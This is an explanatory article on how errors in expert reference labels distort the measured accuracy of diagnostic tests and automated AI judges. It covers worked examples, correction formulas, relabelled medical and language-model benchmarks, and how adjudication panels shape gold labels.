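The panel mislabels 100 patients, even though no panel with the same information could do better. Eighty of the 100 are among the 260 patients whose two results conflict. The panel knows that its verdicts on these 260 are doubtful, but the yes-or-no labels don't record that doubt. Measured against these labels, an index test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 75.9%.

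In Jenniskens's base scenario, the panel has four tests, each with 70% sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence is 20%. The same index test then appears to have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 75%. Giving the panel more tests or better ones reduces the bias. Changing the prevalence has irregular effects, because it can move every patient with the same test results across the 50% threshold for diagnosis. In the base scenario, a patient with three positive results out of four has a 58% chance of disease, so the panel diagnoses it. At a prevalence of 10%, the chance falls to 38%, so the panel doesn't diagnose disease in a patient with the same results.

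Leaving out patients with doubtful labels would make the test set easier, just as leaving out doubtful items does in a safety benchmark, and Jenniskens advises against it. The same caution applies to the AUC of 0.887 in the sepsis trial, because it was calculated on the 290 patients whose labels nobody disputed.

### Comparing two judges

Developers often care less about a judge's exact sensitivity than about which of two judges is better. If both judges' errors are independent of the labels' errors, the comparison holds up much better than the scores. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, makes this easy to see:

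apparent index = true index × (share of "unsafe" labels that are correct + share of "safe" labels that are correct − 1)

In the example, the factor is 0.82 + 0.98 − 1, or about 0.79, so the judge's index falls from 0.85 to 0.67. The same factor applies to any other judge scored on the same labels, so the judges' ranking does not change as long as the labels are better than chance.

When two judges with equal specificity differ in sensitivity, label errors also preserve the direction of the difference but shrink it. Judges with true sensitivities of 90% and 80% appear to have 74% and 66%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 8. At a prevalence of 1%, the gap would be only 3 points, which a small benchmark could easily miss.

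Menten and Lesaffre (2015) found much the same in simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. An imperfect reference standard usually had little effect on the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities, but it distorted odds ratios, even when all errors were independent. In the example above, the true odds of catching an unsafe reply are 9 to 1 for the better judge and 4 to 1 for the other, a ratio of 2.25. The ratio measured against the imperfect labels is 1.48.

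Menten and Lesaffre estimated the specificities of two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. When they treated microscopy as perfect, the estimates were 78.3% and 81.5%. When they allowed for infections that microscopy misses, both estimates rose by almost 13 points, to 91.0% and 94.1%. The difference between the tests barely changed, from 3.2 points to 3.1.

The comparison can fail badly when one judge misses the same kinds of unsafe replies as the labellers. Judge A is the judge in the worked case. Judge B has the same true accuracy, but the 100 unsafe replies it misses are all among the 200 that the labellers missed. Judge C misses no unsafe replies and has the same specificity as A and B.

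| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, independent errors | 90% | 95% | 74% | 93% |
| Judge B, shares the labellers' misses | 90% | 95% | 83% | 94% |
| Judge C, misses nothing | 100% | 95% | 83% | 93% |

Judge B looks clearly better than judge A, although they are equally accurate. Judge B also ranks slightly above judge C, which catches every unsafe reply that judge B misses. The labels wrongly mark those replies as safe, so judge C's correct catches count as false alarms.

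If judge B also flagged all 180 safe replies that the labellers wrongly marked unsafe, and its total number of false alarms stayed the same, its apparent sensitivity would be 100% and its apparent specificity 96%, both higher than the true values. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that in imaging, an imperfect reference standard can raise or lower a test's measured accuracy, depending on whether the test and the standard tend to err on the same patients. McHugh and colleagues consider inflation rare, because random noise in either the test or the labels makes their errors coincide less often. In Menten and Lesaffre's simulations, differences between tests were strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference standard's, as judge B's are here, and the other's were not, as with judge A.

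The benchmark's scores can't show how often a judge and the gold labels miss the same danger, because a shared miss is scored as a correct pass. Some shared misses seem likely when developers train a judge on labels from the same clinicians who later supply the gold labels, or when the judge and the clinicians follow a rubric that omits a danger. A ranking of judges is therefore most trustworthy when the judges were built in similar ways, and least trustworthy when one of them was trained on the labellers' earlier work.

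### Estimating how often a model behaves unsafely

Label errors also distort estimates of prevalence. If labellers or a judge mark each reply, the rate they record is

observed rate = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

The same labels, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, would overstate the unsafe rate of a model that gives an unsafe reply 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 replies, the labellers would catch 160 of the 200 unsafe ones and wrongly mark 196 of the 9,800 safe ones as unsafe. They would record 356 unsafe replies, or about 3.6%, and more than half of these would be false alarms.

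Label errors make the recorded rate of unsafe replies too high when the true rate is low, and too low when the true rate is high. Lee and colleagues give the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel as (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is 9.1% for these labels. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the recorded rate falls only from 3.6% to 2.8%, which understates the improvement.

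The Rogan–Gladen correction reverses this calculation and recovers the true 2%. It divides by Youden's index, so it fails when the index is zero, which means that the judge flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate and its verdicts carry no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the formula to estimate a model's failure rate and requires the judge to be better than chance.

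Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They used a language model as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be acceptable for a win rate near 50% but is too wide to be useful for an unsafe-behaviour rate near 2%.

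For rare behaviour, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In calibration on 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 91 of the 94 pairs that were not similar, a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, because false alarms alone could explain a rate that low. With three errors in 94, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. A safety team with a calibration set of that size could not distinguish a model that behaves unsafely 2% of the time from one that never does.

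With fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often recommendation systems suggest titles that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Lee and colleagues' variance formula can be used to estimate how many calibration labels are needed. If 2% of replies are truly unsafe and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, calibrating on 500 safe and 100 unsafe replies leaves a margin of error of about ±1.6 percentage points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of replies. With 5,000 safe replies, the margin falls to about ±0.5 points. Adding unsafe replies hardly helps. Their rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels suggests about nine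 safe replies for every unsafe one in this case.

Sometimes it is better not to use the judge at all. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate the judge with using them to estimate the rate directly. The judge helps most when the true rate is near 50%. For the judge in the worked case (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) and a large budget, their formula gives a lower variance for the judge-based estimate at a true rate of 10%. At 2%, direct human labelling has less than a third of the variance of the judge-based estimate.

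The correction also cannot help when a judge flags no items. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case in *Catching One in Five*, a study of their company's food-ordering chatbot. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the company's software never passed the model's quality scores to the gate. Zhang and colleagues found this fault by reading the notes, and no correction formula could have revealed it.

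Errors in the calibration labels cause a less obvious failure. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when unsafe replies are more common in the calibration set than in the test set, provided that the judge's true error rates stay the same. But this requires correct calibration labels. Suppose researchers calibrate the judge from the worked case on those imperfect labels, at a prevalence of 10%. They will estimate its sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 93%. If they then use the judge on a model with a true unsafe rate of 2%, it will flag 6.7% of replies. That is less than the 6.9% they expect from false alarms alone, so the corrected rate is −0.3%. The apparent error rates were valid only at the prevalence at which they were measured. A calibration set that deliberately includes many unsafe replies is therefore risky unless its labels are very good.

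### When the judge's error rates depend on the system

Researchers often calibrate a judge once and then use it to compare several AI systems, which assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

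| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse and gave an interval that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts, relying on them less as the judge gets worse. It did identify the better model, but it overstated that model's lead.

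A poor judge could explain the failure in that case, but the shared correction also failed on the mathematics questions, where Mistral Large was more accurate and its index did not differ clearly between the models. The two models were practically tied on these questions, but the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's index for each model and the difference between them, and treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for shared calibration. The same check would be harder to carry out in safety evaluations, where labels are less certain than the answer keys used here.

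*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines the problem for AI agents, which work through long sequences of actions. If a judge is less accurate on long records than on short ones, and one agent produces longer records than another, the judge's average error rates will differ between the two agents, even if their identities are hidden. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which the sensitivity of three judges fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of records to 18–48% on the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that length may not be the cause.

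They derive the bias that remains after correction. In terms of unsafe behaviour, with 0 marking the calibration set and a the agent under test, it is

bias = [π(Se_a − Se_0) + (1 − π)(Sp_0 − Sp_a)] / (Se_0 + Sp_0 − 1).

Small changes in the judge's accuracy matter when the true unsafe rate, π, is small. Suppose the judge's specificity is 95% in calibration but 93% on a new agent, and its sensitivity stays at 90%. If the true unsafe rate is 2%, correcting with the calibration figures gives an estimate of 4.3%. Two agents swap places in the ranking when the difference between the biases in their estimates outweighs the true difference between their rates. Taking a majority vote over several of the judge's answers does not reliably help, since it can make errors more likely on records the judge usually gets wrong.

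In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, the shared correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of each agent's records. The researchers first predict every outcome from the judge's verdict and features such as length. They then use the labeled sample to measure the prediction errors and correct the average for them. If people label one record in ten, each error in the sample counts ten times. This method, called augmented inverse-probability weighting, is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Its largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time.

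Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested the method on live judges and real agents, and they treat the experts' labels as correct. A random audit corrects the judge's errors but leaves the experts' errors in place. With labels like those in the worked case, the audit's estimate for a model that is unsafe 2% of the time would converge to 3.6%.

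## The same test set scored against different reference standards

The calculations so far assumed that the correct labels were known, but benchmark developers don't know them. They can still find out how much their results depend on the labels by scoring the same answers to the same items against two sets of gold labels. Any difference in the scores comes from the labels alone.

When the reference standard changes, only the items whose labels change can affect a score. Suppose an old panel and a new panel label the same 1,000 replies safe or unsafe and disagree on 100. An automated judge matches the new panel on 70 of these and the old panel on 30, so switching to the new labels gives it 40 more matches and raises its accuracy by 4 percentage points. A second judge that splits evenly on the 100 disputed replies keeps its old score, so it falls behind the first if its lead was smaller than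 4 points.

### Retinal photographs before and after discussion

Krause and colleagues got two reference standards from the same three retina specialists. The specialists first graded every photograph independently. They then reviewed each image on which they had any disagreement, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they agreed. One standard is the majority of their independent grades, and the other is the grade they finally agreed on.

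The two standards differ on 113 of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade, or about 6%. Discussion raised the grade on 97 of these and lowered it on 16. The number of photographs graded as having any retinopathy rose from 264 to 335, while the number graded as having moderate or worse disease rose only from 195 to 210.

Measured against the adjudicated grades, individual graders miss about a quarter of the moderate or worse cases:

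| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases. In 22 of those 25, the majority had graded the eye as having no retinopathy rather than mild retinopathy.

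The specialists' figures are probably too high, because they were scored against a consensus they helped to make. They discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so if all three overlooked a lesion, each was scored as correct. The ophthalmologists had no part in the consensus, so some of the gap between the specialists' majority vote (88.1%) and theirs (83.8%) may come from this advantage in scoring rather than from greater skill.

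A retina specialist also assigned a cause to each of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority grade and the adjudicated grade. In 69 cases (36%), the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the earliest sign of the disease. In 39, the dispute was over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and in 30 it was over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

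Voting is poorly suited to the most common of these errors. If each of three graders has an even chance of noticing a faint microaneurysm, at least two will notice it only half the time, and otherwise the majority will vote that it is absent. At least one grader will notice it 88% of the time, and in a discussion that grader can point it out to the others.

Krause and colleagues also compared an older grading model with a new one against both standards. These are the AUCs for moderate or worse disease:

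| Reference standard | Old model | Old model, sharper images | New model | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.034 |
| Specialists' adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 | 0.044 |

The new model scores higher under both standards, but its lead is almost a third larger under the adjudicated labels. (The abstract of Krause and colleagues' journal version gives the old model's AUC as 0.934, which would make the lead larger still.) Sharper images alone account for about three quarters of the gain under majority labels, but about two fifths under adjudicated labels.

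The pattern reverses for mild or worse disease. Raising the image resolution improved the AUC by less than 0.01 when the majority vote was the standard, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grade was. A plausible reason is that a microaneurysm could fill a single pixel or less in the old model's images. Sharper images would make microaneurysms easier to detect, but detecting them would barely improve the AUC if the majority vote had missed them. A developer with only the majority labels would probably have concluded that higher resolution wasn't worth using to detect mild disease.

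The new model's larger lead may overstate its advantage in grading the disease. Its developers chose its settings using 3,737 other images graded by the same adjudication procedure, so the model may fit that procedure's biases as well as the disease.

### Voting rules and the number of "true" nodules

Krause and colleagues changed how the specialists reached a label. Researchers can also keep everyone's marks the same and change only how many people must agree. In the lung CT study by Armato and colleagues, the four radiologists together marked 71 lesions as large nodules, but all four agreed on only 24 of them. A detection program that found exactly those 24 would have a sensitivity of 100% if the rule required all four marks, and 34% if one mark were enough.

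The panel's membership also matters. In a later exercise, four thoracic radiologists independently marked nodules on 25 scans, and researchers formed panels from every grouping of two or three of them. Depending on the panel, the scans contained between 15 and 89 "true" nodules, with an average of about 50. The researchers then scored the radiologists left off each panel. Their mean sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 83.2%, and their mean number of false positives from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan, depending on how the panel defined the truth.

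An invented safety example shows how voting rules can produce such a spread. Three clinicians label 10,000 replies, of which 1,000 are truly unsafe. Each clinician has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent. The automated judge under test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| A reply counts as unsafe if | Replies labelled unsafe | Share of these truly unsafe | Judge's measured sensitivity | Judge's measured specificity |
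|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any clinician flags it | 2,276 | 44% | 42% | 95% |
| At least two flag it | 961 | 93% | 84% | 94% |
| All three flag it | 513 | over 99% | 90% | 91% |

The any-reader rule labels every reader's false alarms as unsafe. The judge correctly marks most of those replies safe, so the judge's measured sensitivity falls sharply. Requiring unanimity removes the false alarms but also labels 488 of the 1,000 unsafe replies as safe, which lowers the judge's measured specificity. The recorded rate of unsafe replies ranges from 5% to 23%, depending on the rule.

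Real items also differ in difficulty, which the example leaves out. The nodules that every radiologist marks tend to be conspicuous, so an outside reader will find most of them too. A unanimous standard is therefore an easier test of sensitivity, and a developer could get a more flattering figure just by requiring more radiologists to agree.

Miller, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2004), in *Gold standards and expert panels*, examined whether the choice of rule could also change which of two methods looks better. Fifteen readers searched 90 chest CT cases for nodules with and without detection software. Because doctors seldom biopsy small nodules, three experienced panelists decided which nodules called for action, and the main analysis counted only those on which all three agreed. Miller and colleagues then repeated the analysis with other definitions of the truth. They also repeatedly drew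 new panels of one, two or three panelists at random, because ordinary confidence intervals treat the panel as fixed and leave out the uncertainty about who happened to be on it.

Changing the definition of the truth changed the results for both methods, but by similar amounts, so the comparison between them held. This is to be expected when the same readers work with and without the software, because the panel's mistakes should affect both sets of readings in much the same way. Two automated judges built by different companies may have less in common. Benchmark developers can repeat Miller and colleagues' check with almost no extra work if they have kept each labeller's votes and not only the final label.

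### Cases the panel could not place

Both of these comparisons kept their direction when the labels changed, but a study of knee X-rays had a less stable result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested whether an AI assistant helps untrained people recognise osteoarthritis. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged the same 50 images in two sessions four weeks apart, once alone and once with a classifier's advice. The researchers wanted an assistant that was believable but often wrong. The images came from a public repository, and the classifier matched the repository's labels on 35 of the 50.

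Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), with grade 1 meaning that the signs are doubtful. According to the repository, 25 of the 50 images were grade 0 and 25 were grade 2 or higher; the researchers had deliberately left out grade 1. One radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's output or the students' answers, and met to settle their differences. They graded 23 images as 1 and judged 21 of the others to show disease and 6 to be healthy. Five images changed from healthy in the repository to diseased, and none changed from diseased to healthy.

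Against the repository's labels, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Against the panel's labels for the 27 clear images, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer statistically significant. The odds ratios below compare the odds of a correct answer with and without the assistant, so that 1 means no effect:

| Images scored | Labels | Odds ratio | p |
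|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 clear images | Repository | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 23 indeterminate images | Repository | 1.37 | <0.001 |
| 27 clear images | Panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| All 50, indeterminate counted as healthy | Panel | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50, indeterminate counted as diseased | Panel | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the estimated benefit is about the same with either set of labels, so the table doesn't quite support the conclusion that wrong labels created a false benefit. The benefit shrank there because the researchers had dropped the 23 images on which it was largest. Dropping them also left less data, which makes significance harder to reach. The direct test of relabelling keeps all 50 images and gives the indeterminate ones a verdict. Whichever verdict they get, the estimate falls and is not significant.

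Judged by the repository's labels, seeing the AI's advice changed 116 answers on the 23 indeterminate images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. The panel, however, considered these images to have no right answer. Baltay and colleagues found little sign that the classifier, which they had trained on other labels from the same repository, was simply reproducing the repository's labelling patterns. Its answers matched the repository's labels on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with those labels, and on 82% of the rest.

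The advice may well have helped somewhat. On the 27 clear images, students changed 61 answers for the better and 40 for the worse right after seeing it, a difference that is just significant (p = 0.046).

Excluding the indeterminate images also made the test easier and left mostly diseased images. The students' accuracy without help rose by 18 points, to almost exactly the 77.8% that anyone would score by answering "diseased" for every remaining image. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, isn't inflated by this imbalance. It rose from 76.4% to 81.0% with the assistant.

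The treatment of the indeterminate images had an even larger effect on how often the students accepted wrong advice, a safety-related measure. With these images excluded, the students accepted wrong advice in 7.8% of decisions, and in every case the advice had missed disease. Counting the images as healthy raises the figure to about 14%, and most of the errors are false alarms. Counting them as diseased raises it to 21%, and all of the errors are missed disease. The students' answers are the same in all three calculations, so a researcher could conclude from these data that AI advice makes people either too relaxed or too alarmed, depending on how the indeterminate images are treated.

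Secondary findings also changed with the labels. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate under the repository's labels, but under the panel's labels the association changed sign and was no longer significant.

Developers of a safety benchmark face the same decision whenever clinicians mark a reply as borderline and the scoring allows only safe or unsafe. Reporting the result with borderline replies counted as safe, counted as unsafe, and left out shows how much the result depends on them.

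### Language-model benchmarks after relabelling

Researchers have re-scored a number of language-model benchmarks in the past year or so, mostly on tasks where an expert can work out the right answer. Of these studies, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) comes closest to changing only the labels. The task is to pick the dictionary sense of a word as used in a sentence. The paper scores one fixed set of predictions against three successively corrected gold standards, and the leading language models' scores rise with each correction.

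Older systems trained on existing annotated text score lower than language models on this task. On one set of labels that was already public, the best language model scored 92.1% and the best trained system scored 86.1%. Correcting the training text roughly halves the gap, which suggests that the trained systems had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

Relabelling can raise scores a great deal. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items checked in two benchmarks for translating English into formal logic. The accuracy of current models was 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected versions. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) judged at least 27% of its test labels to be wrong or impossible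 to calculate, and estimated that the original labels understate the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points.

If correcting the labels raises every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The largest reordering comes from text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which an AI agent turns a question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) corrected a random sample of 100 items from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and ran 16 agents on the original and corrected versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and agents moved by up to nine places. One agent, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

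With only 100 items, agents separated by a point or two could easily swap places by chance. But chance in picking the sample is unlikely to explain most of the reshuffling, because the ranking on the 100 original items correlated strongly with the ranking on the full set of 1,534 (0.85) and only weakly with the ranking on the corrected items (0.32). Jin and Zhu corrected some of the questions as well as the answers, so the shift can't be attributed to the gold labels alone.

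Rankings of image classifiers moved much less. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the original and corrected rankings on a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs. Ignoring ties, about 95% of model pairs kept their order. A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers are re-marked. Correcting the labels changed the marking of almost a fifth of one model's answers, but its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The gain was small because 26% of the answers originally marked wrong turned out to be right, while 13% of those originally marked right turned out to be wrong.

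Changing the reference labels can also reverse a broader conclusion without changing how the models rank. Effective robustness measures how well models do on unusual images compared with what their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For 22 models on ImageNet-Hard, it went from 3.7 points below expectation to 2.1 points above when all the label corrections were applied. On the half of the benchmark that people had corrected by hand, it rose but stayed below expectation.

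Benchmarks for automated judges have the same problem. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which test judges and reward models, which score replies during training. They ran 114 models on every item and flagged the items where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the label. On the preference benchmarks, one highly ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Correcting those labels would lower its score and raise its peers' scores. Land and Bikel can't tell whether the model had seen the benchmark data in training or its developers had tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. They also relied on language models to check which labels were wrong.

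*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6. Human reviewers checked the labels on items where either judge disagreed with the benchmark. With the revised labels, GPT-6's advantage over JEV grew by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another. As with the retinal models, the two systems looked more alike under the original labels than under the revised ones.

Clean before-and-after comparisons are rarer for safety labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses an automated evaluator to decide whether a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, has worked. The evaluator disagreed with the first human labels on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled these without seeing either verdict, and sided with the evaluator on 16 of its 74 apparent misses and 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms. About a fifth of its recorded errors were therefore probably the labeller's.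 But because the reviewers rechecked only the disagreements, they could not catch responses that the evaluator and the labeller both got wrong, so the recheck could only improve the evaluator's score.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found a different fault in MSSBench, which tests whether a model notices danger in a picture. In one item, a user standing on a railway track asks for the best camera settings for photographing trains. Unsafe photographs in the benchmark's chat portion happened to be larger than safe ones. A rule based only on image size was right 82.3% of the time, and only one of seven commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, clearly beat it. Barrios and Barrios corrected for this by selecting a subset where the rule does no better than chance, leaving the labels unchanged. On this subset, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed in first place, while Muse Spark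 1.3 dropped from second to fourth even though its accuracy stayed at 81.8%. The subset has only 88 pairs of scenes, so differences of up to 4.5 points between models could be due to chance.

In many safety evaluations an automated judge produces the labels, so replacing the judge means replacing the reference standard. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on medical chatbots, re-scored every output with two other judges. One of them produced a model ranking similar to the original, with a correlation of 0.86, but the paper advises against taking any single judge's severity scores at face value.

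Sometimes a new standard also changes what the test measures. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) starts with a leaderboard based on which of two medical replies people prefer, then lets clinicians' ratings of harm and accuracy override those preferences. The order of the models changes, but that doesn't make the preferences mistaken, because people can prefer a reply that is less safe.

Data for better comparisons is starting to appear. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, using several language models and human adjudication. Scoring the same safety filters against the old and new labels would directly measure how much their scores change. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses one person's label for most of its human-labelled responses, and its developers plan a larger adjudicated set for the next version.

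### Which standard is nearer the truth

Re-scoring alone can't justify calling the newer labels "corrected". In the opening example, the judge gained 4 points by agreeing with the new panel on 70 of 100 disputed replies. The scores would be the same whether the new panel had fixed 70 of the old panel's mistakes or made 70 new mistakes of a kind that the judge also makes.

Baltay and colleagues claim only that their conclusions changed when they switched from one expert standard to the other. Before their panel conferred, its members agreed only slightly on the five grades (a kappa of 0.18), and after discussion they sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received the same three initial ratings. They also graded more severely on average than the repository did, which could mean that the repository's grades missed disease or that the panel overdiagnosed it.

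Krause and colleagues have a better case for preferring their adjudicated grades, because the specialists had looked at the disputed images again and could point to particular lesions. But the specialists still had only the same flat photographs, so they had to infer swelling at the centre of the retina from visible deposits. Krause and colleagues suggest adding a scan that shows the retina in cross-section.

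A blind third opinion can help when no better test exists. Ye and colleagues asked physicians to calculate 50 of the disputed MedCalc-Bench scores without seeing the original labels or the new ones, which came from repeated runs of a language model. The physicians' answers matched the new label in 74% of cases and the original in 20%. This is good evidence for the new labels on those items, but the percentages don't describe the whole benchmark because the researchers chose the items from the largest disagreements. Only one physician worked on each item, so any mistake by that physician would have been treated as the correct answer.

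## What adjudication panels do to expert labels

Adjudication panels exist partly to catch mistakes that would go unnoticed if one expert settled a disputed label alone. Several experts check one another's labels before one becomes the gold label. But an expert who has seen a colleague's label no longer gives an independent opinion, so a panel can spread mistakes as well as correct them. The outcome depends heavily on which labels each expert sees, in what order, and who makes the final decision.

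### Arbitration by a senior reader

Arbitration usually starts with two readers who label every item independently. If their labels match, the label stands, so nobody reviews an item on which both made the same mistake. If their labels differ, a senior reader examines the item and decides.

In an invented example, two clinicians label 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. Each clinician overlooks 20 of the unsafe replies, and an arbiter who never makes a mistake decides every dispute. The result depends on whether the clinicians overlook the same replies:

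| Unsafe replies | Independent misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians flag the reply | 64 | 75 |
| Only one flags it, so the arbiter decides | 32 | 10 |
| Neither flags it, so nobody looks again | 4 | 15 |
| Labelled unsafe in the end | 96 | 85 |

Clinicians who tend to miss the same unsafe replies agree more often and send the arbiter fewer disputes, but they leave almost four times as many unsafe replies labelled safe. A developer can check for this by sending the arbiter some undisputed replies along with the disputed ones. If each clinician also flags 5% of the safe replies by mistake, independently of the other, the two clinicians with shared misses will both label about 827 replies safe. A random 200 of these would contain three or four unsafe ones.

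*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared arbitration with majority voting and with a single reader. Readers at a Wisconsin reading centre, each with over ten years' experience, graded photographs of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale. The researchers ran each procedure twice from the beginning. For arbitration, the second run used two new readers and a different senior reader.

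The weighted kappa between the two runs was above 0.8 for all three procedures and highest for majority voting. However, majority voting left 11% of the eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two (about 14 eyes versus 2), so Domalpally and colleagues recommend arbitration as the standard method. Excluding the ungradable eyes may also have raised the kappa for majority voting, since the remaining eyes would be easier to agree on if the excluded ones were difficult. A single reader's kappa was also above 0.8, so adding a second reader and an arbiter may improve repeatability little when everyone has had the same long training.

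### Discussion until the panel agrees

The Eustachian tube, which connects the middle ear to the back of the nose, can open too little or too much, and no accepted test settles the diagnosis. Smith, Takwoingi and colleagues (2018), in *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, divided six specialists into two discussion panels of three and shared 116 patients between them. Both panels diagnosed 20 of these patients, so the study also shows whether a second panel would reach the same answers.

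Each specialist first diagnosed the patients independently, using a slide that summarised the history, examination and hearing tests. A unanimous diagnosis stood without discussion. For the other patients, the panel held a teleconference in which the members explained their diagnoses and tried to agree. If they couldn't, a two-to-one vote decided the diagnosis.

The two panels reached the same diagnosis for 15 of the 20 shared patients, with a kappa of 0.55 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.89). An automated judge that reproduced one panel's labels perfectly would therefore score 75% against the other's. With so few patients, the true agreement rate could be from about 51% to 91%. Most studies have only one panel, so they cannot estimate this rate.

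Smith and colleagues had decided in advance how to resolve conflicts between the panels. They gave priority to diagnoses that were unanimous from the start, then to those agreed on through discussion, and last to those decided by vote. These rules settled three of the five conflicts, and the researchers excluded the other two patients from further analysis. This ranking makes sense if easy agreement is a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable to assume unless the specialists share a mistaken habit.

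### Discussion in writing

Experts can also discuss disputed items in writing, each at a time that suits them. Panel members take turns reviewing and grading each item again until all their grades match. Nobody has to travel, and the exchange leaves a written record.

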